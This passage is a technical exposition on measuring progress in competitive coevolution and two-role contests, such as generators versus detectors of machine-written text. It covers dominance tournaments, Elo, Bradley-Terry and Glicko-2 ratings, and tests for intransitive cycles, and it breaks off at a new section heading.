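In the historical test, Simione and Nolfi compared each generation's score against contemporary opponents with its score against older ones. Predators from generation 130,000, for example, did significantly better against prey from generation 70,000 than against prey of their own time. The predators are the same in both matches, so the difference must come from the prey. Predators that had never improved would pass this test as long as the prey kept getting harder to catch. The final predators' higher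 scores against ancient prey, taken alone, are likewise evidence about the prey.

The global test keeps the opponents fixed instead. Against prey from generation 150,000, predators from generation 80,000 did significantly better than those from generation 30,000 and earlier. Against the final predators, prey from generation 120,000 did significantly better than those from generation 70,000 and earlier. These results show that the tested robots improved. In the runs without the filter against narrow specialists, the same test gave one isolated significant result, which is easy to get by chance with so many comparisons.

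Even with the better test, it is unclear how long the predators kept improving. Predators from generation 140,000 did not do significantly better against the final prey than predators from generation 40,000. They may have nearly stopped improving by generation 40,000, but each condition had only five runs, so the test could easily have missed a moderate gain.

### The dominance tournament

Stanley and Miikkulainen (2004), in *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification*, object to the way a master tournament counts wins. Suppose strategy A defeats 499 of 500 opponents and strategy B defeats 498. The master tournament ranks A higher, even if B always beats A. A win count doesn't show which opponents a strategy can beat, so a population may be switching between alternatives even when its counts keep rising.

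The dominance tournament builds a list of strategies, starting with the champion of the first generation. Each later champion joins only if it beats every strategy already on the list. A newcomer that beats the fourth strategy but loses to the third stays off. This rule prevents the list from containing a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

Stanley and Miikkulainen used the dominance tournament on a duel between two simulated robots. Each robot collects food for energy and tries to collide with its opponent when it has more energy. Comparing two strategies took 288 games, covering 144 arrangements of food from both starting positions. Comparing every pair of champions from a 500-generation run would have taken about 36 million games. The dominance tournament needs far fewer because a champion drops out at its first defeat. In thirteen runs with their main method, the lists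 of dominant strategies grew to between 11 and 19 entries.

The 499-versus-498 objection is right about what a count leaves out, but it does not show which strategy is better. If B's only advantage is that it beats A, someone who will face all 500 opponents should still prefer A. The dominance rule also leaves out any champion that loses to an earlier strategy on the list, even if it beats fourteen of them easily and loses narrowly to the fifteenth.

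A contest with two roles needs a modified rule, since discriminators do not play against each other. The rule could be that a new discriminator dominates an old one if it catches at least as much from every generator. D2 then dominates D1, but D3 catches less from G1 than D2 does, so it does not dominate D2. The list of dominant discriminators therefore ends at D2, although the master tournament would rank D3 first. The rule is even stricter for generators. G3 evades D1 and D2 far better than G1 does, but it doesn't dominate G1 because D3 catches 80% of G3's texts and only 70% of G1's.

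Organisers can publish both the mean and the dominance list. The mean measures how well a system does on average against the opponents in the table, and the dominance list shows whether it reached that score without getting worse against any of them.

### Opponents from outside the contest

All these methods are biased when the opponents come from the same contest. D2's team could study G1's texts before submitting, but D1's team could not. D2's higher detection rate against G1 may therefore reflect familiarity with that one generator. Above the diagonal, the generators have the advantage. G3's team had seen D1 and D2 and may have tuned G3 to evade them, but it had not seen D3. The rise down the last column, from 30% to 50% to 80%, could come partly from this difference.

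Testing against opponents that neither side has seen avoids the problem. In evolutionary experiments, researchers can take these opponents from separate runs that started from different random populations. Stanley and Miikkulainen played the top strategy from each run against the dominance lists of the other runs. A strategy's score against a list was the highest level it could defeat divided by the number of levels in the list, so a strategy that could beat up to the 13th of 15 levels scored 86.7%.

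The top strategies from the main method, which lets neural networks grow during evolution, averaged 91.4% on this test. Those from runs with large networks of fixed size averaged 40.4%, a level the growing networks reached after about 24 generations on average. A team looking only at its own run of fixed networks could have seen its dominance list lengthen steadily for 500 generations, with no way of knowing how weak its strategies were.

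Simione and Nolfi made a similar check by testing the same final predators against prey evolved with and without the filter. The predators did significantly better against the prey from the unfiltered runs, so the filtered runs had produced prey that were harder to catch.

In the Core War experiment, Kumar and colleagues used human-written programs as the outside opponents. They ran the contest 96 times, starting from a different human-written program each time. Average generality, the share of the outside opponents that a program beats or ties, rose even when each program trained only against its immediate predecessor.

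Kumar and colleagues also recorded each winner's score against every human-written program separately. Across the 96 runs, winners with unrelated starting points increasingly succeeded and failed against the same opponents as the rounds went on, although their source code stayed as varied as before. This convergence makes it less likely that the rise in the average was an accident of a few runs, though Kumar and colleagues describe the convergence as weak and visible only in the aggregate. Training against a longer history also reduced rock-paper-scissors cycles among the programs by 77%.

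The programs improved, but the language model that wrote them, GPT-4.1 mini, stayed the same throughout, so the rising scores are not evidence that the model became better at Core War. The measure also counts ties as successes, which rewards a program for surviving as well as for winning. This made little difference for one of the best programs, which beat 80.1% of the human-written programs and beat or tied 84.5%.

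Organisers of a text-detection contest could get the same benefit by running every round's entries against a few generators and discriminators that no participant ever sees. They should withhold the scores from those matches until the contest is over, or participants will gradually become familiar with the private opponents too.

### Which side improved faster

When one side picks the other's tasks, it is harder to tell which side improved, because the tasks can become easier or more difficult without either side gaining skill. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) describes a contest of this kind, in which a generator plants faults in data pipelines and a solver has to find them. The solver wins if it names the right cause and has inspected at least half of the evidence leading to it. Otherwise the generator wins. After each round, the generator chooses new faults based on the solver's weaknesses.

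With GPT-5 as the solver, the generator's estimated chance of winning fell from 93% to 42% over the contest. With the older GPT-4o mini, it rose from 78% to 89%. Kwok and colleagues caution that when a model's weights are frozen, such figures describe the competition and are not evidence that the model learned anything. They write that determining which role improves faster would also require the ratings over time and a "fixed-plan replay control" that separates changes in the solver from drift in the difficulty of the generator's tasks.

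One way to run that control is to save the tasks from one contest and give them, in the same order, to the solver from every round. Any change in the results must then come from the solver. Comparing these results with those from the live contest shows how much the choice of tasks contributed.

Kwok and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B as the solver over six rounds, with the generator selecting a new batch of tasks each time. The solver's average rating rose from 1438 to 1790 in the second round, fell to 1514 in the third and ended at 1666. Its accuracy in naming the cause rose from 89.6% to 99.3%. On a frozen set of tasks, however, the trained model named the right cause in 5 of 128 attempts, the same number as the untrained model. The trained model had inspected enough evidence in four of its five correct attempts and the untrained model in two, a difference too small to mean much.

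Training did help in a separate experiment where every version of the model faced the same batch of about 500 new tasks, with accuracy rising from 29.2% to 36.7%. But the choice of tasks affected accuracy far more than training did. Before any training, the model scored about 90% on the first batch in the six-round contest, 29% on this batch and 4% on the frozen set.

A fixed plan has to include more than one opponent. If the organisers of the invented contest used only G1, the discriminators would score 80%, 95% and 70%, and D3 would look like the worst. If they used only G2, the scores would be 50%, 80% and 95%, and D3 would look like the best. Showing which role improved faster also requires testing every generator against the same frozen discriminators.

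## Elo-type ratings for contests with two roles

A contest with 50 discriminators and 50 generators produces a results matrix with 2,500 cells, too many to read easily, so organisers often publish ratings instead. Most of these ratings derive from the system Arpad Elo devised for chess around 1960.

### Turning detection rates into rating points

If competitors A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, Elo's formula predicts that A will score, on average,

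E = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. The 400 is a convention that makes a lead of 400 points equal to odds of 10 to 1. Solving for the difference gives

R_A − R_B = 400 × log₁₀(E/(1 − E)).

In a detection contest, each machine-written text can count as one game, which the discriminator wins by flagging the text. The discriminator's expected score E is then the detection rate, and the rating gap is the log-odds of detection, scaled so that one unit of natural log-odds is about 174 points.

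| Detection rate | 30% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator's lead in points | −147 | 0 | 147 | 241 | 512 | 798 |

After each game, Elo's system moves both ratings. If A's actual score was S, A's new rating is

R_A + K(S − E),

and B loses whatever A gains. The constant K sets the size of the step. Chess typically uses 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices. With K at 32, a discriminator rated 241 points above a generator gains 6.4 points for each text it flags and loses 25.6 for each one it misses. If it really does catch 80% of the texts, the gains and losses cancel out over time.

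### Fitting all the results at once

The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, uses the same formula but assumes that each competitor's strength is constant. It estimates all the ratings together, by finding the values that make the observed results most probable. In practice this means maximising the log-likelihood, the sum over all games of

S log E + (1 − S) log(1 − E).

For a single game, the slope of this expression with respect to A's rating is a constant times (S − E), which is also the Elo update. Elo's system therefore moves the ratings one step up this slope after each game, using only that game. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) derive this link in *am-ELO* and point out that ratings updated one game at a time rarely settle. A batch fit repeatedly adjusts the ratings using all the games until the slope is zero, at which point each competitor's predicted total score equals its actual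 total.

Standard statistical software can fit the ratings, because the model is a logistic regression. *SciArena* (2025), which ranks models on questions about scientific literature, represents each comparison as a row with 1 for the first model, −1 for the second and 0 for all the others. In a contest with two roles, the discriminator gets the 1 and the generator gets the −1.

If a discriminator catches every text it is given, raising its rating always makes the results more probable, so the best-fitting rating is infinite. The usual remedy is to add a mild assumption about which ratings are plausible. *ArtifactArena* (2026), a tournament between artifacts built by AI models, assumes before using any results that ratings are spread around 1000 with a standard deviation of 800.

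### Generators that never meet

Two generators can't play each other the way two chess players can, so the fit compares them through the discriminators they have both faced. D1 catches 80% of G1's texts and 50% of G2's, so by that comparison G2 is 241 points stronger.

This works only if a chain of matches connects every competitor to every other. The published matches in the invented contest form three separate pairs, so D1, D2 and D3 can be compared only after replay adds matches that connect the pairs.

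*Auto-Research Arena* (2026) rates software for automated research in two unconnected pools, one for each underlying model, and sets the average rating in each to 1500. It correctly compares ratings only within a pool, since a 1600 in one need not represent the same strength as a 1600 in the other.

Even in a connected contest, the results determine only the differences between ratings, so someone has to choose the zero point. For example, *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) sets the lowest-rated model in each game to 0.

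Ratings can also be unreliable when too few shared opponents connect the players. *CHSM8* (2026) rates chess programs from 64,746 games, but the public models never played each other and are linked only by their games against the chess engine Stockfish and the developers' own three models. When the developers replaced ratings based on Stockfish alone with a fit to all the games, their own models rose by about 115 points and two of them overtook Stockfish, while models that had done well against Stockfish fell.

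In contests with fixed roles, ratings also mix skill with any advantage of the role. A statistician can separate the two in chess because players alternate between white and black, but a discriminator never plays as a generator. Raising the permitted false-alarm rate from 5% to 10%, for example, would raise discriminators' ratings relative to generators' even if no system had changed. The rating gap between a discriminator and a generator therefore predicts only the detection rate under the contest's rules, not which system is more skilled.

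### Competitors that keep changing

Updating Elo ratings after every game, often called online Elo, makes the ratings depend on the order of the games. Suppose A and B both start at 1000, K is 32, and each wins once. If A wins first, A rises to 1016 and B falls to 984. B's win is then a mild upset, so B finishes at about 1001.5 and A at about 998.5. Reversing the order puts A ahead by the same margin, while a batch fit gives them equal ratings in either order.

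A three-point difference hardly matters, but the effect of game order grows over long sequences of close results. In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 games between two models and reshuffled the same results many times. The ratings were stable when the better model won 60% of the games, but when it won 51% or 55%, a single ordering could rank the weaker model higher, especially with a large K.

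They recommend averaging over at least 100 orders. That helps, but the average can still differ from a batch fit. Liu and colleagues averaged Elo ratings over 1,000 shuffles of 4,321 votes on 20 chatbots, and Koala-13B ranked above Vicuna-7B. The batch fit ranked Vicuna-7B higher. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to online Elo giving too much weight to Koala's many wins over weak models.

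Shuffling doesn't help when the competitors really do change, because the order then carries information. Online Elo can follow such changes, but slowly. Suppose a discriminator starts level with its opponents, and its team then replaces it with a version that catches 80% of their texts. With K at 16, its rating rises by an average of 4.8 points per text at first, and by less as it approaches the 241-point lead that corresponds to an 80% catch rate. Even if the opponents' ratings stay fixed, it needs almost 40 texts to cover half of that distance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a trade-off in choosing K, where a larger value makes ratings adapt faster but also makes them noisier.

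Normally the opponents' ratings also move, which is worse because every point the improved discriminator gains comes from a generator, so the generators appear to decline even if nobody has changed them. Online ratings are also subject to the Red Queen effect. In the invented contest, ratings kept under the two team names would settle 241 points apart and stay there for all three rounds.

The solution is to treat each frozen version as a separate competitor and fit all the results together. D1, D2 and D3 then have separate ratings, none of which needs to change over time. *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026) does this for 167 players, including older builds of the same models. It combines all 87,958 matches in a single Bradley-Terry fit, with one model's rating fixed at 1000. Separate fits to two halves of the prompts gave almost identical rankings (a rank correlation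 of 0.989).

There is a good case for online Elo in other settings. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) tested eight datasets, from chess and tennis to votes on chatbots, and found that none fitted the Bradley-Terry model. Elo and its close relatives still predicted the next game better than more flexible methods on most of the datasets. Flexible methods have more parameters to estimate and so need more games per player, but the average StarCraft player in the data had only 39.

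By contrast, an adversarial evaluation with replay has few competitors and many texts per match. Online Elo makes more sense when organisers can't freeze a system, for example because it calls a commercial model that the provider keeps updating.

Tang and colleagues also warn that a batch fit can rank players wrongly when some pairs meet far more often than others, even if a consistent ranking exists and the number of games is unlimited. When every pair is equally likely to meet, the fitted ratings rank players by their average win rate. Organisers should therefore use the same number of texts in every cell if they can.

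### What Glicko-2 adds

An Elo rating based on five games looks the same as one based on five thousand. Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, calls this the system's fundamental weakness. His Glicko systems give each rating a rating deviation that measures its uncertainty. The rating plus or minus two deviations gives a 95% interval, so a discriminator rated 1250 with a deviation of 40 probably has a true rating between 1170 and 1330.

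The deviation also controls the size of rating updates. Glickman explains in *Glicko-Boost* that players with large deviations usually have large rating changes, and that results against them have little effect on their opponents' ratings. A newcomer's rating can therefore become accurate quickly without distorting everyone else's. Glicko-2 adds a third number, volatility, which is high for players whose results are erratic.

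Organisers who use a batch fit can get intervals by bootstrapping, which means resampling the results with replacement many times and refitting the ratings each time. If the texts within a topic or match are related, organisers should resample whole topics or matches instead of single texts. *CodeClash* (2025), which runs multi-round tournaments between coding models, notes that the rounds of one tournament are not independent.

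### A tournament between checkpoints

In 2018, Olsson and colleagues applied Glicko-2 to a contest with two roles. They trained one generative adversarial network on photographs of house numbers and saved 20 checkpoints each of its generator and discriminator. Every generator then played every discriminator. Because the checkpoints were frozen, they switched off the Glicko-2 feature that makes a rating less certain when a player is inactive.

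The generators' ratings rose through training and tracked an established measure of image quality about as well as their win rates did. When Olsson and colleagues left out matches between checkpoints from distant stages of training, win rates stopped being informative because each generator was matched only with discriminators from about the same stage. The ratings still showed the improvement because overlapping matches linked the early checkpoints to the late ones.

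In a larger tournament, Olsson and colleagues compared six models and entered real photographs as an extra "generator". The ratings mostly agreed with Fréchet distance, a standard measure of how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones. The main disagreement was over one model, which had the highest rating of the six, just below real photographs. Fréchet distance ranked it behind two others, while a third measure scored it above the real photographs. Olsson and colleagues thought the ratings best matched how the images looked, though they call that judgement anecdotal.

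The method depends on having competent discriminators. In a toy problem, once the generator had completely mastered the task, its discriminators stopped giving useful judgements, and ratings based on them were poor. Discriminators trained against ten past generators kept their ability and gave better ratings.

Olsson and colleagues warn that win rates and ratings are comparable only within one tournament. Reproducing a rating requires reproducing the pool of competitors it came from, and ratings can drift as competitors join and leave. Their tournaments had 20 to 60 discriminators, so removing one made little difference, but they caution that removing one could matter much more in a smaller tournament.

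### Setting puzzles and solving them

Some contests have two roles but let every competitor play both. In *The Token Games*, Henniger and Poesia (2026) had 18 language models set programming puzzles for one another. Each puzzle is a short program, and solving it means finding an input that the program accepts. The setter must also supply a solution. If that solution is wrong, the solver gets a point. If it is right and the solver fails, the setter gets a point. If both succeed, the round is a draw.

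Each pair of models played six duels of 14 rounds, alternating roles, for 918 duels in all. Henniger and Poesia fitted Bradley-Terry ratings to the results and measured the two skills separately.

| Model | Rating | Valid puzzles solved | Rounds won as setter | Own puzzles with a wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1746 | 98.9% | 60.4% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1445 | 97.6% | 38.2% | 9.7% |
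| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1000 (fixed) | 69.5% | 1.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5.5, low effort | 739 | 89.3% | 9.5% | 66.4% |

GPT-5.5 at low effort solved far more puzzles than Claude Haiku 4.5 but has a rating 261 points lower, so the rating is not a reliable measure of problem-solving. GPT-5.5 gave away a point in two-thirds of its rounds as setter by supplying a wrong solution, while Haiku set easy puzzles and rarely made that mistake.

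This is largely because a correct answer to a valid puzzle earns only a draw, so most of the variation comes from the setters. The overall ranking nearly matches a ranking by setting skill alone. Setting and solving skill have a rank correlation of 0.81 across all 18 models, but the exceptions are large enough that a contest of this kind should publish a rating for each role. A team that enters both a generator and a discriminator should likewise receive a rating for each.

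The ratings are fairly stable. Henniger and Poesia ran the whole tournament three times, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.95. Individual pairings were less repeatable. The result was the same all three times in 61% of them, and each model won at least once in 18%.

### How much the set-up can move a rating

A rating can also depend on choices that reports often leave out. DeepSeek first reported a rating of 2,029 for its R1 model on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, but a later report gave 1,530 for the same version. In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of such differences by testing five models on past Codeforces contests. They calculated each model's rating from where it would have finished among the human participants.

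Three choices made a large difference:

| What changed | Largest difference for one model |
|---|---|
| Whether failed attempts came before or after the successful one | 394 points |
| Which division the contest came from | 1,122 points |
| Running the same model again on the same contests (average over eight) | 349 points |

"Order" here means the order in which a model submits its attempts within a contest. Codeforces penalises failed attempts that come before a success, so a model places higher with the same set of programs if it submits the correct one first. This is separate from the order of matches, which affects online Elo.

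These are maximums, and typical effects were smaller. For DeepSeek v3.1, the order of attempts changed the rating by an average of 17 points with three attempts and 70 with nine. The difference between divisions comes from only two contests in each, with DeepSeek v3.1 averaging 2070 in the second division and 948 in the fourth, which is meant for weaker participants. In one contest, the model solved one problem in one run and none in another, and that single problem changed its rating by 1,348 points.

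Zheng and colleagues conclude that nobody should compare Elo scores from evaluations with different or unreported settings. That seems right for ratings based on a few contests. In a detection contest, the equivalent settings are the false-alarm rate, the topics, the number of attempts and the choice of opponents.

### Ratings for the invented contest

The invented contest has a complete results matrix, so its ratings can be found with a simple method. The method converts each detection rate to rating points, then chooses the ratings whose differences fit the nine results with the smallest total squared error. With a complete matrix, the gap between two discriminators' ratings is the average of their gaps against each generator. D3 is 364 points worse than D2 against G1, 271 better against G2 and 241 better against G3, so its rating is 49 points higher.

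The names below have their ratings in brackets, with D1 fixed at 1000. Each cell gives the detection rate the ratings predict, then the actual rate.

| | G1 (863) | G2 (912) | G3 (1132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **D1 (1000)** | 69%, actual 80% | 62%, actual 50% | 32%, actual 30% |
| **D2 (1220)** | 89%, actual 95% | 85%, actual 80% | 62%, actual 50% |
| **D3 (1269)** | 91%, actual 70% | 89%, actual 95% | 69%, actual 80% |

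D3 stands 49 points above D2 and 269 above D1. The lead over D1 is solid, but the lead over D2 is uncertain because its standard error is about 46 points with 100 texts per cell. The leads also depend on the method, since a Bradley-Terry fit to the same table puts D3 about 74 points above D2 and 257 above D1. Entering a second copy of G1 would put D2 ahead of D3 by 54 points.

The worst prediction is for D3 against G1, where the ratings imply a detection rate of 91% but the actual rate is 70%. Testing on more texts would shrink the uncertainty around each rating but leave the prediction near 91%.

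Leaving out distant matches, as Olsson and colleagues did, would hide the problem. Without the matches between D3 and G1 and between D1 and G3, the fit reproduces the other seven results to within about one percentage point. It gives D3 a rating 512 points higher than D1's and predicts that D3 catches 99% of G1's texts.

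## Checking whether one number per competitor is enough

The ratings for the invented contest predict that D3 catches 91% of G1's texts, but it catches only 70%. The gap may be a fluke of a small sample, or one number may not be enough to describe each system's strength, in which case no set of ratings will fit. Organisers can check for the second possibility with a short calculation on the results matrix, and then check whether noise could explain the result.

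### The loop condition

Suppose that players A, B and C have ratings a, b and c that predict their results exactly. On the log-odds scale, Elo's formula makes each prediction a difference between two ratings. Going around the loop from A to B to C and back to A, the differences cancel:

(a − b) + (b − c) + (c − a) = 0.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) prove in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that, when every pair of players has met, Elo ratings can reproduce the win probabilities exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of three players.

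This condition is stricter than having no rock-paper-scissors cycles. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A has to beat C 69% of the time. If A beats C 90% of the time instead, the order of the three players is still obvious, but no ratings can reproduce all three results.

When the condition fails, the log-odds can still be split into a transitive part and a cyclic part. Each player's rating is its average log-odds against all the players, counting itself as zero. The transitive part for each pairing is the difference between the two players' ratings, and the cyclic part is the remainder. Each player's remainders add up to zero, so they don't affect its rating.

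### AlphaGo and Zen

Balduzzi and colleagues tested this on eight Go programs: seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and an older program called Zen. Zen forms a cycle with two of the AlphaGo versions. One relies on a value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other relies on a policy network, which suggests moves.

| Pairing | Actual win rate of the first | Elo's prediction | Multidimensional Elo's prediction |
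|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. It requires the three log-odds to sum to zero, but the actual win rates are all above 50%, so their log-odds are all positive.

Splitting the log-odds into cyclic and transitive parts shows where the wrong favourites come from. A win rate of 100% has infinite log-odds, so suppose it is 99%. The log-odds are then 0.85 for the value version over the policy version, 4.60 for the policy version over Zen, and 0.41 for Zen over the value version, which sum to 5.85. The cyclic part is a third of that, or 1.95, in each pairing. Subtracting it leaves transitive parts of −1.10, 2.65 and −1.54, which make the policy version a 75% favourite over the value version and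 the value version an 82% favourite over Zen. Both favourites are wrong, as in the table, though the percentages differ because Balduzzi and colleagues fitted all eight programs together. The policy version's record against Zen raises its own rating and lowers Zen's by more than their other results can offset.

Multidimensional Elo, or mElo, adds a term for the cyclic part. In its simplest form, each competitor i has a rating rᵢ and two more numbers, xᵢ and yᵢ, and the predicted log-odds of i beating j are

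rᵢ − rⱼ + (xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ).

Each player's two extra numbers define an arrow from the origin. The extra term is zero when two players' arrows point the same way, and it changes sign when the players swap places. With three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart, each player has the same advantage over the next one around the circle. A length of 1.5 makes that advantage 1.95, the value needed here.

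Across all eight programs, mElo cut the overall error (the square root of the summed squared errors) from 0.85 to 0.35. But eight programs have only 28 pairings, and this form of mElo uses 24 numbers to describe the programs, so it would have fitted much better than Elo whatever the results were.

### The same test with two roles

Discriminators don't play each other, so a detection contest has no loops of three. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives the condition for any connected set of pairings: the log-odds must sum to zero around every closed loop. The shortest loop in a detection contest has four steps, such as D2 to G1 to D3 to G2 and back to D2. In terms of the log-odds of detection, its sum is a two-by-two contrast:

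(D2 against G1 − D2 against G2) − (D3 against G1 − D3 against G2).

The first bracket measures how much easier it is for D2 to catch G1 than G2, and the second measures the same for D3. If the log-odds were the discriminator's strength minus the generator's, both brackets would equal G2's strength minus G1's, and the contrast would be zero. In a complete results matrix, ratings can reproduce every result only if every such contrast is zero.

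For D1 and D2 against G1 and G2, the contrast is

(1.386 − 0) − (2.944 − 1.386) = −0.17.

For D2 and D3 against the same two generators, it is

(2.944 − 1.386) − (0.847 − 2.944) = 3.66.

Of the table's nine contrasts, the four that include both D3 and G1 lie between 2.77 and 3.66, while the other five lie between −0.71 and −0.17. This suggests that the large contrasts come from the match between D3 and G1.

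The next table shows what remains of each log-odds after subtracting the ratings' prediction.

| | G1 | G2 | G3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **D1** | +0.60 | −0.51 | −0.09 |
| **D2** | +0.89 | −0.38 | −0.51 |
| **D3** | −1.49 | +0.89 | +0.60 |

The squares of these remainders add up to 39% of the total variation in log-odds. The largest remainder accounts for the failed prediction. D3 has a high rating because it does well against G2 and G3, and G1 has a low one because D1 and D2 catch most of its texts. From these two ratings, the formula predicts log-odds of 2.34, or 91%, for D3 against G1. Subtracting 1.49 gives 0.85, which corresponds to the actual rate of 70%.

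The contrast also explains why D3's lead over D2 depends so much on the choice of opponents. The lead changes by 635 points between G1 and G2, which is the contrast of 3.66 converted to rating units. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, prove that whenever the log-odds fail to add up, at least two match schedules lead to different long-run Elo ratings. Each schedule has a unique set of final ratings, so playing more games under the same schedule makes the ratings more precise, but they still depend on the schedule.

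The ratings also depend on the fitting method unless every contrast is zero, which is why the least-squares and Bradley-Terry fits gave D3 different leads over D2. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) notes that a complete, balanced schedule lets a fit to numerical margins recover the transitive part, but it gives no such guarantee for a Bradley-Terry fit to wins and losses.

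The two-role version of mElo gives each discriminator and each generator one extra number, and adds the product of the two to the log-odds. For the invented contest, this reduces the unexplained variation from 39% to under 1%, and all nine predictions come within four percentage points of the actual rates. A close fit is unsurprising, though, because the model has eight free numbers and the table has only nine results.

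### A clear order that ratings still get wrong

A nonzero contrast doesn't always mean there is a cycle. The contrast for D1 and D2 against G1 and G3 is −0.71, but D2 catches more than D1 from both generators, and only the size of its lead changes. With D2 and D3, the order reverses, since D2 is better against G1 and D3 is better against G2.

Ratings can misrank players even when each player beats everyone below it more often than not. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, describe three-player games in which player 1 narrowly beats both of the others, while player 2 beats player 3 by a wide margin. Suppose player 1 wins 55% of its games against each opponent and player 2 wins 90% of its games against player 3. Player 1's average win rate is 55% and player 2's is 67.5%. When all pairs play equally often, Elo-type ratings rank players by average win rate, so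 player 2 is rated above player 1 despite losing most of their games against each other.

Bertrand and colleagues call this a failure of Elo, which is fair if a rating is meant to predict who wins a given match. But someone who will face both opponents equally often and wants to win as many games as possible should still choose player 2.

Their alternative gives each player a strength and a consistency. The log-odds of a win are the difference in strengths multiplied by both players' consistencies, so a consistent player reliably beats weaker players and loses to stronger ones. These two numbers are enough to put the three players in the right order.

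Xing shows that the same pattern can come from the judge instead of the players. In his example, A is better than B and B is better than C, but evaluators find A's advantages hard to notice and B's advantage over C obvious. Although the majority prefers the better item in every pairing, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first. When people or language models decide who won, organisers should check the judge before concluding that the competitors have peculiar strengths.

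### Telling a cycle from noise

Contrasts calculated from a finite number of texts are almost never exactly zero. For independent texts, the variance of a cell's log-odds is about 1/(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of texts and p is the detection rate. The variance of a contrast is the sum of the variances of its four cells. With 100 texts per cell, the contrast of −0.17 is well within noise, but the 95% interval for the contrast of 3.66 runs from 2.23 to 5.08. If the texts are related, estimating the variance again requires resampling whole topics.

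Checking contrasts one at a time doesn't work for a large contest. With 50 systems on each side there are about 1.5 million contrasts, and some 75,000 of them would fall outside their 95% intervals by chance alone. A simulation can test the whole table at once:

1. Fit the ratings and record the share of variation that they leave unexplained.
2. Treat the fitted probabilities as the truth, and simulate the whole contest with the same number of texts per cell.
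3. Fit ratings to the simulated results and record the unexplained share again.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times, and see how often the simulated share is as large as the real one.

In the invented contest, with 100 texts per cell, noise alone would leave roughly 3% of the variation unexplained, far below the actual 39%.

Another check is to hide some results and try to predict them. The earlier fit that left out the two most distant matches failed this check, since it predicted that D3 would catch nearly all of G1's texts. The check is especially useful for deciding whether to use a more complex model. Bertrand and colleagues hid 20% of the results in a range of games and compared how well several models predicted them. On tables of pure noise, models with more parameters predicted worse because they had fitted patterns that weren't there.

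When competitors beat one another in a real cycle, collecting more data will not reveal a best one. *Intransitive Machines* (Poddiakov, 2018) describes a set of four dice, designed by the statistician Bradley Efron, in which each die beats the next with a probability of two-thirds and the last beats the first with the same probability.

*Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection* (Luo and Liu, 2026) asks whether the results contain any evidence of a ranking. Its test, SigRank, measures the share of the results that differences in score can explain. It then flips the winner of each comparison at random many times and checks how often chance produces a share at least as large. In one example, with five objects and sixteen comparisons, scores explain 86% of the results, and only 28 of the 65,536 possible patterns of flips give a share that large. In a second example,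 with the same pairings but mostly cyclic results, scores explain 6%, and 90% of the patterns give at least that share.

A significant result on this test doesn't rule out cycles, since a table can contain both a strong ranking and a strong cycle. A non-significant result doesn't prove that there is no ranking. In detection contests, if discriminators win most of their matches, score differences can explain that by giving every discriminator a higher score than every generator. The test could then be highly significant even if all the discriminators were equally good.

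### Cycles among language models and their judges

In votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbots' answers, Xing found a cyclic component larger than sampling noise would produce. Luo and Liu analysed votes from the same site for the LLaMA and Pythia families of models. SigRank and a Bradley-Terry analysis both gave evidence of a ranking among the LLaMA models, but they gave contrasting evidence for the Pythia models.

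Language models that act as judges produce cycles too. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Xu, Ruis and colleagues gave judges three models' answers to the same instruction and had them compare each pair. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when the three models were about equally good. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 21% to 23%. Tossing a coin for each comparison would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so the weaker judge was not much more consistent than chance. Xu and colleagues suspect that it couldn't tell the answers apart and relied on biases, such as a preference for whichever answer came first.

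Both judges are now old models, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that rewording the judge's prompt brought only limited improvement.

Averaging removed most of these inconsistencies. Across 20 models and a whole set of instructions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, Xu and colleagues found no case in which model A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. The sizes of the wins were still inconsistent, and ranking models by their win rate against a single baseline gave different orders for different baselines.

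### How a cycle appears over time

In a contest with rounds, a cycle can look like steady progress. Each new version beats the opponents its team built it to beat, while an old weakness returns unnoticed. Replay showed this in D3, which did worse against G1 than D2 had. If the next generator goes back to G1's methods, it will get more texts past D3 than G3 did. The discriminator team may respond by restoring D2's abilities, and after several rounds of apparent improvement both sides could be using their old methods again.

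Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *JiangJun*, found a cycle among three successive versions of a program trained to play xiangqi, or Chinese chess. The first beat the second 62% of the time, the second beat the third 54% of the time, and the third beat the first 63% of the time. (Their text names the wrong winner for the last pairing, but they present the three as a cycle.) They played at least 100 games per pairing. In 100 games, a 54% win rate is well within the range of chance, so the second version may not be better than the third. The evidence for the cycle as a whole is stronger. Its log-odds sum to 1.18, more than three standard errors from zero, so a single rating per version would probably fail even if one pairing were actually a tie. This assumes that Li and colleagues didn't pick these three out of many versions because they formed a cycle.

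### The spinning-top hypothesis

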